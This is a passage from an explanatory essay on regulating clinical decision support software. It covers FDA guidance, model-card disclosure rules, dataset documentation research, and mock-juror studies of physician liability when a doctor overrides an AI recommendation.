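Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the FDA's latest guidance on clinical decision support software, dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance gives the agency's interpretation of the law and isn't binding. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to support independent review, the software or its labelling should identify its purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant facts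 about the patient and what is known and unknown. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave missing and corrupted inputs as examples of unknowns.

If the software shows missing inputs, a blank under "pain on exertion" might prompt Maria's doctor to ask about it. But if the software has already turned the blank into a "no", he can review the whole basis of the recommendation without finding out about the stairs. The test therefore protects doctors better from hidden calculations than from incomplete records.

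The test also concerns what the manufacturer intends, so a product could pass even if busy doctors accepted nearly everything it recommended. The FDA partly addresses this by considering how automated the software is and how quickly a professional must decide (National Law Review). A tool for urgent decisions may fail the test because nobody has time to review its reasoning. A chest-pain score in an emergency department might be one, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

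The FDA used to expect software outside device regulation to offer a list of treatment options, and argued in 2022 that a single output makes automation bias more likely. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now won't enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. The evidence for preferring lists is mixed. In one of the radiology experiments, a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

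### Documents about training data

A separate American rule requires companies that make certified health record software to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply with it and the data used to train them. The federal office that certifies the software adopted the rule in a package called HTI-1, and companies had to comply from January 2025. They must provide 31 pieces of information for each tool, including its purpose, uses to avoid, how its developers chose patients for the training data, how well those patients represented different groups, and how relevant the data are to the places where people will use the tool.

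A doctor could learn from this information that a model was built on data from patients unlike hers, but she might not learn that most of their records didn't mention exertion, because the list doesn't specifically include how often each input was missing. The software also only has to make the information available to a limited set of identified users, who may work in the hospital's IT department. If the hospital buys a tool from a company other than its records vendor, the vendor doesn't have to supply the information about that tool.

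In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these disclosures, often known as model cards, as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The 2024 requirements continue to apply unless a final rule repeals them.

Other documentation standards are voluntary. The international STANDING Together project published 29 recommendations in December 2024, after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for people preparing health datasets, who should explain in plain language why the dataset exists, who is in it and who is missing, how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any biases they know of. The other 11 are for people using datasets, who should identify groups at risk of harm, compare a model's performance across those groups and report how they dealt with the data's limits.

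These recommendations respond to a lack of information. Wen and colleagues (2022) reviewed public collections of skin images that researchers could use to train cancer detectors. Of the 106,950 images in the openly accessible collections, only 2,436 (2.3%) came with the patient's skin type. Documentation for commercial models had similar gaps. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 of Epic's prediction models with published reporting guidelines, and the typical document contained only 39% of the applicable items.

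There is less evidence on whether anyone reads such documents. In an experiment by Boyd (2021), 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud as they worked on an unfamiliar dataset, and 11 had a datasheet describing it. Those 11 opened the datasheet and mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and an engineer choosing data has more time and reason to read its documentation than a doctor seeing a patient.

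Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had descriptions with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but popular projects also have more people to write it. The section on what to consider before using the data tended to be the shortest. Neither study shows that reading about a dataset changed how a clinician treated a patient.

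### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Doctors may also worry about how a court would judge an override. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story. An AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants judged whether the physician had acted reasonably, which is central to malpractice liability.

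Physicians who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care were judged more favorably than those who rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care gave no similar protection. The first result alone doesn't show that people penalize physicians for overriding the AI, because the physicians who rejected standard care also gave non-standard care.

The second result helps to separate the two. Suppose participants give a physician credit s for standard care and credit f for following the AI, and that these add up. Accepting standard advice earns s + f, and rejecting it earns nothing. Accepting non-standard advice earns f, and rejecting it earns s. If participants judge the physicians in the two non-standard cases about equally, f must be about as large as s. On this reading, participants did judge physicians more harshly for overriding the AI, and this cancelled out the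 benefit of giving standard care.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested disagreement more directly in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

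| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI raised perceived liability by 16.6 points for the brain bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. Each story had five versions, each read by roughly 130 people, and both differences have a margin of error of about 11 points. Agreeing with a mistaken AI lowered perceived liability only slightly, and these small falls, shown in the middle row, could easily be due to chance.

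Participants may have had good reason to blame the radiologist more, because if software found the bleed, a careful person could perhaps have found it too. But that inference is weaker the more healthy scans the software also marks. A program that marked half of all scans at random would find half of the bleeds by luck. Bernstein and colleagues gave some participants the AI's error rates, which tended to reduce support for the patient. A hospital that knows how often its software raises false alerts therefore has information that could help a doctor defend an override.

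The pattern also depends on what the software recommends. Doctors have a legal reason to act on alarms, because ignoring one that proves correct looks bad, but much less reason to follow a reassuring output such as Maria's 2. If her doctor sends her home and she has a heart attack, that output may barely protect him. Doctors' fear of contradicting a high opioid score fits this pattern, although in that case they also fear regulators and the police.

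Both experiments leave out overrides that turn out well. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alerts spares patients unnecessary tests, but she gets no credit from a jury because nobody sues her. If she dismisses the one true alert, she may face more blame than if the hospital had never bought the software. This could make doctors follow alerts they think are wrong, but the experiments only measured the opinions of members of the public and didn't test how doctors behave.

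Real trials also differ from the stories. Jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, and many claims settle before trial. In most European countries, judges decide malpractice cases without a jury. The EU has also made it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect needn't prove negligence. National law still governs a doctor's own liability.

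### Whether a doctor can use the right to override

Doctors could overrule most software before legislators regulated it. Legally requiring this ability matters most where a product would otherwise act on its own or a hospital would treat its output as final. In other cases, the value of an override depends on what the doctor knows. If she overestimates the importance of Maria's clammy skin, the right to overrule lets her replace the software's estimate of 5% with a less accurate one.

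General information about a dataset is rarely enough to show which patients the model is wrong about. A document might warn that pain on exertion was often missing from the training records, but the doctor has to remember this when she meets Maria. A more useful rule would require the screen to mark any answer that the software had filled in for this patient. The doctor would then know what to ask, and asking would take less than a minute. Researchers could test this by comparing how often doctors ask with and without the mark.

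In the invented sepsis example, 4 of about 153 warnings were correct. A nurse who spent three minutes checking each one would need more than seven and a half hours to find those four. She has the right to disregard a warning, but she doesn't have time to work out which ones are false. A hospital could give her that time by hiring more staff or raising the alert threshold, although a higher threshold would miss more cases of sepsis.

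Legislators could also reduce the legal risk, for example by protecting a doctor who examined the patient, found a fact the software didn't have and recorded it before the outcome was known. Maria's doctor would need to write only that her pain came on when she climbed stairs and went away when she rested. The protection shouldn't cover every override, since many are mistaken, and a rushed doctor might copy a standard sentence into every file. But an honest note would give a court evidence of what the doctor knew at the time and add the missing fact to Maria's record.
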